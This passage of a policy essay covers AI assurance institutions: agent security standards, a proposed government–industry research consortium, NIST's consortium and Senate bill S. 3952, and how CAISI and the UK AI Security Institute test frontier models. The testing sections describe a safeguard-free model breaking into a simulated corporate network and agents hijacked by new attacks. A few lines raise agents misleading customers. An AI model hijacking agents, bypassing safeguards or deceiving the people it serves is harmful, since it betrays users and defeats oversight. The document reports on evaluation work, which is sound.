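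The results so far include Riggs and colleagues' summary of the responses on security. NIST can use this summary to decide what to work on next, but a hospital that has to configure an agent this month needs something more specific.

### Standards and deployment

One objection is that companies are already selling agents and cannot wait for NIST. Online services are making their own rules in the meantime. Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* reports that United Airlines has announced it is blocking agents from booking flights for customers. This protects the airline from some mistakes and abuse, but it also shuts out agents that would have followed their instructions.

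A service may block agents unintentionally. Kawale (2026), in *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct*, describes asking an agent to buy a last-minute train ticket in India. The railway's website rejected the agent 30 times because its filter could not distinguish an agent working for a real passenger from a malicious bot. The agent got the ticket 21 minutes after sales opened. The National Payments Corporation of India is developing a protocol to verify agents.

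Companies have also built their own authorisation systems. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a purchase in which the customer approved a particular flight and price, and Mastercard's system checked the payment against that approval. The agent never received the card number. If the details had not matched, the payment would have failed.

A check like this could have stopped an agent from switching to an unapproved gift card. It might not catch an agent that misleads the customer before the approval, for example by making up a departure time. To prevent that, the customer would have to get the flight details directly from the airline. It is also unclear whether an approval in one company's system would be recognized in another's.

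The objection is therefore right about timing, but that doesn't mean NIST should rush out a complete standard. Attacks change too quickly. Testers using new attacks could hijack one model 81% of the time, even though it would have passed a test based on the attacks available in 2024. Identity, permissions and log formats change more slowly, and organisations need to agree on them before their systems can work together. NIST could standardise those first and leave the choice of attacks to competitions and institutes that update their tests every few months.

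Letting industry lead would probably produce usable rules sooner, since companies already run the systems. But a payment company, an airline and an agent's developer would each prefer rules that make someone else pay when a booking goes wrong. A standard can require a record of what the customer approved and what the agent then did, but deciding who bears the loss is a matter for contracts, courts and legislators.

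## The research consortium

Kraprayoon's consortium would pay university researchers to study companies' models under government direction. The United States already has a much larger consortium at NIST, but it uses a type of agreement that does not allow payments to outside members for research. A Senate bill would create another consortium, mainly to give advice.

### What each party gives and gets

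DARPA and NSF would jointly lead the consortium. Kraprayoon sees NSF as the natural funder of fundamental research and DARPA as better suited to riskier programmes with national security uses.

| Party | Contributes | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Money for staff, administration and strategic direction | Rights to use the results for government purposes |
| Companies | Access to models, computing credits and engineering expertise | Publicly funded researchers working on their deployment problems, early access to results, shared costs and full commercial rights |
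| Universities | Researchers and facilities | Funding, and access to models and computing power |

The government would get "unlimited rights for government purposes", a phrase that mixes two licences found in American defence contracts. Unlimited rights let an agency use a result for anything and let anyone else do the same, while government purpose rights let it share the result only for the government's own uses. Kraprayoon probably means the narrower licence, because the companies' commercial rights would be worth little if the government could give every result to a competitor.

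He leaves other terms open, including whether universities may publish everything they find and whether a company outside the consortium can buy a licence.

### From proposal to shared result

Suppose a university team wants to know what happens when hospitals' AI purchasing agents, built on rival companies' models, compete for a supplier's last gloves. The government has listed interactions between agents as a priority, so the team proposes an 18-month project. It asks the consortium for $2 million for salaries and asks three member companies for access to their models, computing credits and some of an engineer's time.

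Before an experiment, the parties agree which model versions the team will use, who may read the logs and when the team may publish. The team then builds a simulated market with 30 agents and puts it through 1,000 shortages. When all 30 agents use the same company's model, the supplier runs out in 10% of the shortages. When three companies' models each control ten agents, the supplier runs out in 35%. Judging by the logs, this seems to happen because one model orders more whenever stock falls, and another treats other buyers' large orders as a sign that the shortage will get worse.

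The team writes software that lets a supplier reserve a fair share for each hospital, and the supplier now runs out in only 8% of the mixed runs. Each company can build the software into its products and sell it. The Department of Veterans Affairs can use it in its own hospitals and pay a contractor to adapt it for them. A private hospital has no such right, so it must buy the software from a member or wait for the team to publish the method.

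No single company could have run the mixed test without its rivals' cooperation. The team could have bought ordinary access to all three models, but it would have lacked the engineers and perhaps the detailed logs. A company's terms of service might also have restricted the experiment.

### Choosing a funding instrument

Kraprayoon proposes running the consortium under other transaction authority (OTA), a legal power to fund research through flexible agreements. He also recommends several other instruments for technologies at different stages of maturity. NIST relies on another instrument, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

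| Instrument | How it works | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Other transaction | The parties negotiate their own terms, outside ordinary procurement and grant rules | Several organisations contribute different things |
| CRADA | A federal laboratory and a partner share staff, equipment and data, but the laboratory cannot pay the partner | Government scientists do part of the research |
| Fast grant | Agency staff approve a small award without the usual outside review | An early idea needs a quick trial |
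| Prize | The government pays whoever meets a published target | Success is easy to check and many approaches might work |
| Focused research organisation | A temporary, independent team works full time on one technical goal | The work is too big for a university laboratory and unprofitable for a company |
| Advance market commitment | The government promises to buy a product that meets its specification | Engineers could build it, but demand is uncertain |
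| Patent pool | Owners license their patents through a single agreement | The technology exists, but many organisations own parts of it |

An other transaction suits the glove project because a university, three rival companies and two agencies all need terms on logs and ownership. Under an ordinary federal grant, a university can usually keep ownership of what it invents, which might deter the companies. But under an other transaction, the agency has to negotiate protections, such as audits, that standard rules would have supplied.

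A fast grant would suit the first month's work, when nobody knows whether mixed groups behave differently. NSF has two such programmes, EAGER and RAPID. A prize would make sense later, once the team has a simulated market in which anyone can test a remedy. But prizes favour entrants who can pay their own costs. If an entrant spends $1 million for a 10% chance of winning $5 million, its expected winnings are $500,000, so it needs another reason to enter.

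Kraprayoon's example of a project for a focused research organisation is a secure environment for training large models across a whole computing cluster. He would also use advance market commitments for technologies with clear milestones. Suppose a chipmaker must spend $300 million to design a secure processor and would earn $5,000 on each one. It has to sell 60,000 to break even but is sure of selling only 20,000. If the government commits to buying the other 40,000, the chipmaker can go ahead. The government pays nothing if the processor fails to meet the specification.

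Kraprayoon proposes a patent pool as a fallback if the parties can't agree on a consortium. A pool makes existing inventions easier to use, but it doesn't give researchers access to a model.

### NIST's consortium

The consortium's founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. The planned work included developing benchmarks for harmful capabilities, testing environments, guidance on red-teaming and tools for authenticating digital content. NIST's member list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Boeing, Carnegie Mellon University and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. MeriTalk also names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

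This breadth helps with standards, which have to work for a seed company as well as for OpenAI. It is less useful for confidential research, since few companies would discuss a weakness in an unreleased model with 280 organisations. The CRADA also limits NIST's support, because it lets NIST lend the glove team a scientist or a laboratory but not pay the team's salaries.

Outsiders can't easily tell what the consortium has produced. NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and credited it with laying a foundation for measuring AI worldwide, but did not name a finished guideline or test. NIST has published a good deal on AI since 2023, and the members' contributions are hard to separate from those of its own staff.

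Work began in January 2024 but evidently slowed or stopped. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, updated in July 2026, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August. Existing members first had to sign an amended agreement. One of the six task groups will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on false information, leaks of sensitive data, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models. This group aims to make the models usable for intelligence analysis, so it comes closest to the security research that Kraprayoon wants.

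The founding notice described the consortium's work as "open and transparent". Under the amended agreement, members may say publicly only that they are collaborating with NIST, and they must use a prescribed paragraph to say it. NIST also wants to review drafts of opinion articles. Some control is reasonable, because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a government endorsement. But the rule also makes it harder for a member to complain publicly that the consortium is achieving little.

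### The Senate bill

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), a U.S. Senate bill, would write both CAISI and a consortium into law. Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper introduced it on February 26. NIST's director would have 180 days to form a consortium of companies of all sizes, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups.

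The director would have to consult this consortium at least once a quarter and report to Congress each year on what its members had contributed. The annual report would address the uncertainty about what NIST's present consortium produces, but the bill gives the new consortium no budget and no power to choose research projects. Its job is to support CAISI, whose 17 listed functions include red-teaming, examining weaknesses in the chip supply chain and listing occupations that need AI training.

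The bill's testbed programme has more in common with Kraprayoon's plan. NIST and the Department of Energy, in coordination with NSF, would bring companies and national laboratories together to test AI systems, in classified facilities if necessary. Developers of models, agents and robots could volunteer their products. The programme would end after seven years.

Paying for the consortium could be difficult because the national laboratories would normally charge NIST and NSF for computing power and expertise, and the bill does not authorise a specific sum. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If a single large test used $500,000 of a laboratory's computing time, 20 tests would exhaust the full $10 million.

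Other parts of the bill would:

- create prize competitions, with published targets and methods for checking the results;
- direct the government to identify 20 public datasets as priorities for training and testing AI;
- raise the number of technical experts NIST can hire under a special authority from 15 to 30;
- set up a coalition with allied countries on AI standards, which China could join only after meeting trade conditions;
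- bar organisations controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from using CAISI's resources.

The bill has support from both parties and from groups with different priorities. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* lists the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, and the Alliance for Secure AI among its backers. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that an earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024. That version did not become law.

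S. 3952 was still in committee at the end of August 2026, according to Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation. Its latest recorded action was a star print, a corrected reprint of the text. Senators then left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

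A rival bill from Representative Jay Obernolte has moved further in the House, where the Science Committee unanimously approved it in June. It would put CAISI into law with $20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but Roll Call reports that he withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Earlier that month, he and Representative Lori Trahan had released a broader draft. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it included $100 million a year for CAISI and a testbed programme like the Senate's.

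### MITRE's federal frontier labs

MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, suggested a different arrangement in its response to the White House consultation. Its "federal frontier labs" would involve companies and universities but build on the government's own data and secure computing centres. Companies would help adapt their general models, and the laboratories would train specialised ones for science, defence and intelligence. MITRE estimates that commercially packaged computing units could be running within 12 months of authorisation.

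A laboratory with its own models and computers would depend less on companies' goodwill. Its researchers could examine a model's internals and repeat an experiment on models of several sizes, which researchers in Kraprayoon's consortium could do only if a member agreed. But a specialised government model may behave differently from the frontier models that hospitals and banks buy.

MITRE also aims mainly to build useful AI, with assurance as a supporting task. It would add a network of assurance laboratories for particular sectors, each with realistic simulations and secure data. A health care laboratory could test the hospital's purchasing agent against hostile suppliers before any hospital switched it on. MITRE suggests that existing federally funded research centres could help start this work, and it would be well placed to benefit because it runs several of them.

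### The lesson of SEMATECH

The best-known American precedent is SEMATECH, which 14 chipmakers founded in 1987 when Japanese companies were overtaking them. The US government contributed about $100 million a year through DARPA, and the members together contributed a similar amount. The federal subsidy had totaled more than $800 million when it ended in 1996, and SEMATECH continued on private money.

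SEMATECH's members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they were reluctant to reveal their own. The consortium therefore shifted towards improving the equipment they all bought from outside suppliers. AI companies might likewise cooperate readily on secure hardware or ways of identifying agents but keep their training methods to themselves.

American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s. SEMATECH's part in this is disputed, because other things changed at the same time. The United States and Japan had signed a trade agreement on chips, Intel was selling more microprocessors, and South Korean companies were taking memory-chip sales from Japanese companies.

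Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, looked at research spending instead of sales. They reasoned that a consortium could raise its members' spending by committing them to research that also benefits rivals, or lower it by sparing them from duplicating one another's work. They estimated that SEMATECH lowered members' total research spending by about 9%, or some $300 million a year. This suggests that members saved money by sharing research, so they may have had reason to pay for the consortium themselves. Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, found that members gained more from a sample of projects than the projects cost them, but this does not show whether they needed the subsidy.

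Neither result is decisive, because companies chose whether to join, and members may have differed from other chipmakers in ways that also affected their spending. For Kraprayoon's plan, the history is another reason to spend public money first on research that mostly benefits non-members.

### How much of the plan exists

No agency has set up a consortium with the name and terms that Kraprayoon proposed, but AI Forge, a DARPA and NSF programme, has much of the same structure. The main difference is that Kraprayoon wanted the government to manage the consortium's strategic direction, whereas a forum run by a nonprofit chooses AI Forge's projects.

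The White House has also taken up some of the instruments he favours. According to analysts at the Atlantic Council, its July 2026 science strategy treats focused research organisations and industry consortia as recipients of money that used to go mostly to universities. Agencies with at least $3 billion in research funds had 90 days to explain how they would follow the accompanying budget guidance.

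None of this proves that Kraprayoon's memo had any influence. MITRE and others were proposing public-private research bodies at the same time, and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for a DARPA programme with CAISI and NSF to understand and control AI systems.

### When a company withholds its best model

Under Kraprayoon's proposal, companies would contribute "model access", but he doesn't specify which models. A company could offer last year's model and still get early results from research on its rivals' newest ones. NIST's terms are even looser, since a member can contribute expertise without providing a model. S. 3952 would not fix this, because CAISI would rely on public or voluntarily provided information and the bill gives NIST's director no new enforcement powers.

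A consortium agreement could require each company to give researchers access to the most capable model it sells within 30 days of release, and suspend early access to results for any company that refuses. This requirement would not cover models that companies use only internally. Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious about sharing a model's weights, because each outside laboratory that holds a copy is another place where someone could steal them. Researchers could instead run many experiments on the company's own servers, but only if the company let them see the model's internal activity when they needed it.

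Senator Cantwell now favours a compulsory approach. MeriTalk reports that her October 2026 framework would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks. Such a law could secure access for safety tests, but probably not for open-ended research.

### When a finding embarrasses a member

Suppose the glove team finds that one company's model causes most of the runaway orders. The company would want time to fix the problem, but its rivals would want the finding made public.

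The U.S. Senate bill S. 3952 favours the company on confidentiality. A business that gives material to CAISI would decide which parts are confidential, and only that business and CAISI could see those parts. They would also be exempt from freedom of information requests. CAISI could publish combined results with the names removed, but the bill does not make clear whether the protection covers results that government staff produce by testing a company's model.

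Removing names works poorly in a small group. If the team reports that one of three models caused the trouble, each of the other two companies knows that its own model did not cause it. Those two companies can identify the third by sharing that information, while the hospitals choosing between the models cannot tell which one was at fault.

The parties could agree before the experiments that a company gets 90 days to respond and fix the problem, after which the team publishes its name. Some companies might refuse to join on those terms. A consortium could accept anonymity in early research, which aims to understand a problem, and insist on names when it compares products on sale. Without a rule agreed in advance, the parties would argue about naming after they knew the results, when each had a stake in the decision.

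### When a small company cannot pay

SEMATECH charged members 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5% of its sales, while one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. Critics in the industry complained that this shut out small chipmakers, whose taxes helped to pay for the research.

Kraprayoon doesn't propose a fee, but a start-up that sells purchasing agents may have no frontier model or spare computing power to contribute. It could instead offer, for example, records of how its agents fail in real hospitals. NIST already accepts expertise and data as contributions. The consortium could also charge a percentage of revenue with no minimum, or license results to non-members at a published price. An open licence would reach the most companies but give larger members less reason to join.

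### When one leader loses its money

The president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF by more than half, according to the Atlantic Council. Congress decides the final amount and may reject the cut. If Congress approved it, the cut would affect a jointly led consortium in ways beyond reducing its budget.

Suppose DARPA and NSF each planned to contribute $30 million a year, but NSF could afford only half its share. The total would fall by a quarter, to $45 million, and DARPA would provide two-thirds of it. The consortium would then probably favour military uses over problems such as hospitals' purchasing agents. If NSF's AI budget halved, then to raise the same sum NSF would have to move 10 to 20% of that budget into assurance and security, instead of Kraprayoon's 5 to 10%. Researchers who had just lost other grants would have good reason to object.

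Companies could make up the difference, and the new science strategy requires grant recipients to share costs with a private funder or with state or local government. But a company that pays more will expect more say over the projects, which would push the consortium towards research that companies would probably have funded anyway. The White House budget office has also proposed letting agencies end grants that no longer serve their priorities. A university may hesitate to hire a team for a five-year project if the grant could end early.

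Kraprayoon also proposes raising money through foundations linked to the agencies, such as the NSF Foundation. Gifts could keep a project going in a bad budget year, but a foundation would have to find donors who did not insist on choosing the research. The founding agreement could also guarantee money for projects already under way and state who takes over NSF's role if it withdraws.

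## The government evaluation institute

A government evaluation institute tests frontier models, publishes methods for testing them and reports its findings to officials. It usually cannot make a developer hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards.

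Without the developer's consent, an institute can test a model only after its public release, and only in the version any customer can buy.

The two best-known institutes work under these limits. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known as CAISI until autumn 2026.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | The science department |
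| Yearly budget | $10 million | Roughly $80 million |
| Leadership in November 2026 | The head of NIST, as acting director | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |
| Power to demand a model or stop a release | None | None |
| Reports on tested models | Stopped publishing them by August 2026 | Publishes some, a few with the models' names |

The British budget of $80 million is an estimate, based on the Associated Press' figure that CAISSI's budget of $10 million is one-eighth as large. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and $80 million for 320, with nothing left for computing power in either case.

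### How AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra

UK AISI tested an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released the model in November 2026. That version broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had planned to use as a test for a few months.

Pre-release testing starts with an access agreement, usually a memorandum or contract that sets out which models the institute will get, how early, and who may see the results. In 2024 NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

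The version that AISI received lacked the safeguards against cyberattacks that OpenAI builds into its public models. Testers want such versions because they learn little about a model's ability when it refuses. Suppose a model could write working attacks for 80 of 100 software flaws but refused 99 of the 100 requests. It would score at most 1%, but anyone who bypassed its safeguards would have a far more dangerous tool than that score suggests. The institute therefore has to measure ability separately from the strength of the safeguards.

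The break-in took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the tested models lacked the safeguards used in public versions, but concluded that some British company networks might now be vulnerable.

Governments keep some tests secret because attackers would learn what to try from a published task, and the task could end up in the next model's training data. The developer may then learn only the conclusion. If officials tell a developer that its model helps with one step in making a nerve agent, but not which step, the developer has to tighten its safeguards across a whole area of chemistry, and chemists with legitimate questions will get more refusals.

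After testing, the institute reports weaknesses to the developer, who can fix them before release. OpenAI said it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against risky cyber requests and required further checks for broader access. It is unclear how much AISI's results contributed to these measures, which OpenAI might have taken anyway.

AISI told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about its findings before it told the public. Burnham made a statement on the dangers of AI on Monday, November 30, and AISI published the findings the next day, about two weeks after the model's release. The cyber security centre then warned that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and told organisations to disconnect any system that did not need to be online, advice that companies could have used two weeks earlier.

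### CAISI's tests and its silence

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed testing agreements with three companies. It also chairs an interagency taskforce, set up in November 2024, through which the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments contribute expertise on national security risks. The taskforce gives CAISI, a small office, access to people with security clearances and to the national laboratories' knowledge of weapons.

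The number of evaluations is a poor measure of their value. Forty tests could have uncovered ten serious weaknesses or none, and outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth. The Associated Press reported that in August Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might well want a competent government tester, but it also has an interest in keeping such testing voluntary.

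The centre's director lost the job in April, within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Developers share unreleased models partly because they trust the people who will handle them, so each departure probably makes the next agreement harder to negotiate.

Some of the institute's work reaches the public through a partner. In February 2025 it signed a cooperative research agreement with Scale AI, which builds tests for companies and governments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. A procedure for making a useful material may also make a harmful one, so a model cannot just refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

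Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models often identified that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

DualChem is partly meant to study "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows. Accuracy alone cannot measure this. A model that scores 67% adds little if novices with a search engine could answer 60% of the questions, but a great deal if they could answer only 10%. UK AISI's study of virus recovery included a comparison group for this reason.

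The partnership suits an institute with little money, since Scale supplied labour and the government supplied its knowledge of the risks. The government also chose chemistry as the subject. But Scale has a commercial interest, and says it could repeat the process in any field the government cares about. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The government would have to make sure no developer saw the questions in advance, especially since Scale says the test's value depends on models never having seen them.

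### UK AISI and the withheld models

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament defines its powers, so ministers can change its remit without legislation, as they did its name in 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge it highly effective so far. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests and with attracting technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

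The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also become more willing to name models. The Trends Report of December 2025 named none, but AISI's Zero Energy results named OpenAI's. In another study, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber capabilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The short gap is another reason to test closed models without safeguards, because an open model may offer anyone the same capabilities within months, and its users can remove any safeguards it has.

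AISI can test open models without permission, but its early access to closed ones depends on American companies and the American government. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to an official, the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

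Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. British officials also played down the request to withhold models, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But if AISI can test only some of the leading models, it can miss the most important one.

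The White House reversed its position 17 days after the request became public. AI minister Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the reversal, did not claim it was permanent. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he says that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A 17-day delay includes at least 11 working days. If a company gives AISI a model 20 working days before release, such a delay uses up more than half of the testing time. AISI then has to skip its longer tests or ask the company to postpone the release.

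Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want AISI to depend less on early access. Other institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and AISI could develop it into an industry standard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research on ways to identify agents and trace their actions. These steps would make AISI more resilient, but better tools cannot replace access to the newest models. AISI's predictions about Zero Energy were wrong until it tested one.

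### Executive Order 14409

In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, gave security agencies the leading role in one kind of model testing. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA were to set up a process within 60 days. The order mentions NIST only as a body to consult and does not mention CAISI.

First, the agencies create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is in development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as infrastructure operators, who will get the model early.

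Under the Federal Register text of the order, the 30 days end at the planned release to trusted partners, which could happen well before the public gets the model. Breaking Defense (2026) instead describes the 30 days as coming before publication. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

Shortening the period limits what the testers can do. A team that needs ten days to set up its software and another ten to get the best performance out of the model has ten days left for testing in a 30-day period, compared with 70 in a 90-day period. But for the developer, each extra month means lost sales and more time for a rival to catch up.

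The threshold is also less exact than it sounds. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and a model qualifies by solving 60. If a model solves 55 with basic tools and 64 after two weeks' work on its scaffolding, the NSA's decision depends on how much work its testers put into the scaffolding. AISI found an improvement of about that size in its own scaffolding experiment.

The NSA does not need a developer's permission to designate a model, and it can test one once it is on sale. In that sense, Breaking Defense is right that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. But before release, the NSA can test only what the developer provides. The order imposes no duties on the developer of a covered model, so cooperation is voluntary even after designation.

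Under the order, officials also cannot read its section on frontier models as authority to require a licence, permit or approval before release. This clause does not remove powers they have elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

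American testing is therefore voluntary under the order, but a company that declines may worry about how else the government might respond. Such pressure can get results quickly. However, nobody outside the government knows what rule the company has to satisfy, so even a careful developer cannot be sure that passing the tests will be enough.

The order provides no money of its own. The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. It warns that government systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers.

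### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* describes a 120-day charter and a remit that covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and incident reporting.

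Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names the Force's four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. None of the four leaders comes from NIST, although standards and testing are NIST's main work on AI.

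Within a week the Force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The June order creates no penalty for a company that fails to report, so reporting is in effect voluntary. The companies' White House accord of September 29 was also voluntary.

A coordinator could still reduce duplicated work. If CAISSI, the NSA and CISA each ask a developer for the same model, the developer has to negotiate three sets of terms and protect three copies. One request and one secure test site would save everyone time. But coordination also gives a few officials close to the president more influence over what gets tested and who hears the results.

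### Voluntary or compulsory access

Supporters of voluntary access point out that willing developers give help that would be hard to require by law. AISI, for example, received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and without its public safeguards. A company acting under compulsion might hand over the minimum and have its lawyers answer every question. A developer's engineers also know how to get the best performance from their model, and testers without their help may underestimate its capabilities.

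The developers who most need testing have the least reason to volunteer for it. Suppose four careful companies submit their models and a fifth, careless one does not. The institute can truthfully report that it tested four models and that their makers fixed every serious weakness, while the fifth model goes on sale untested. Voluntary access also gives the institute a reason to be lenient with the four companies, since any of them can withdraw.

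The Congressional Research Service cites a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. In Britain, Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactics, argues in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

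Such a condition would have more force in the United States than in Britain. If a developer sold its model everywhere except Britain to avoid the condition, AISI would have nothing to test before release, and British networks would still face attackers using the model from abroad. A company could also find itself unable to obey both a British law and an instruction from Washington to withhold the model.

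A law could require access to models without giving the institute power over their release. For instance, it could require each developer above a certain size to provide its model, with and without safeguards, 30 days before selling it. The institute would report what it found, and another agency would decide whether to act. Companies would no longer gain an advantage by declining to take part, and they could still offer more help than the law required.

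### Secrecy or publication

The institute has good reasons not to publish everything. Detailed results could show attackers which models help most with which weapons, and a benchmark loses its value once developers can train on it. Companies may also be more open about a weakness if they know it will not become public before they have fixed it.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. When researchers read the logs of a public airline benchmark, they found faults in half of its tasks. Only people with clearances can check the NSA's benchmark this way. If a faulty task makes a model look weaker than it is, the agency may fail to designate a model that should qualify. National Law Review predicts that many questions about the order will remain publicly unanswered because the benchmarks are classified.

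Secrecy also leaves buyers uninformed. A hospital choosing between two models for its purchasing agent cannot use a finding that CAISSI shares only with the developers. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, quoted by the Associated Press, argues that such important decisions need a public explanation.

Publishing the results while keeping the most sensitive tasks secret would meet most of these concerns. In its public account of Zero Energy, AISI reported which models succeeded and how often, which is enough for companies to reconsider their defences. An institute could let a few security-cleared outside experts check the secret tasks. It could also commit to publishing a summary on the day a model is released, so that neither the company nor a minister chooses the timing.

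### Standards agency or security agency

The NSA is well placed to test hacking ability because its staff know attack methods that no university teaches and can handle classified material. NIST would have to borrow much of this expertise and access, as it does through the interagency taskforce.

But the NSA's job also includes breaking into foreign computers. If an unreleased model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the part of the agency that protects American networks will want to fix it, but the part that spies may prefer to exploit it. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to examine models for offensive as well as defensive uses. A developer that submits a model for a safety test may therefore be giving the NSA a hacking tool, and its foreign customers are unlikely to find the agency's approval reassuring.

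A security agency's mandate also leaves out many harms. The order's benchmark covers hacking, so a model that could not hack would fall below the threshold even if it gave patients dangerous advice. Toh worries that treating model safety as a national security issue will overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. NIST is better placed to develop open methods that hospitals, banks and foreign governments can examine and reuse.

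One agency doesn't have to do both jobs. In Britain, AISI, which is part of the science department, published the Zero Energy results, while the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, told companies how to respond. The American government could divide the work similarly, with the NSA running classified hacking tests and CAISSI handling everything that can be done openly. For that to work, CAISSI would need a larger budget and have to start publishing again.

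### Close to the leader or at a distance

The Associated Press reported in November 2026, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

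The British case shows what an evaluation institute can achieve when it is close to the prime minister. Burnham's office published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the day after it was dated. Burnham used AISI's research to call for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and he offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A report to a junior official would be unlikely to have had the same effect.

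An evaluation institute's closeness to a leader is riskier when the leader already has a view. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, so a CAISSI finding of serious danger would contradict the president to whose office its staff informally report. Burnham's position creates the opposite temptation, because he has made AI a priority for Britain's G20 presidency next year and an alarming result from AISI helps his case more than a reassuring one. AISI's staff may resist this temptation, but they must know which findings will get attention in Downing Street.

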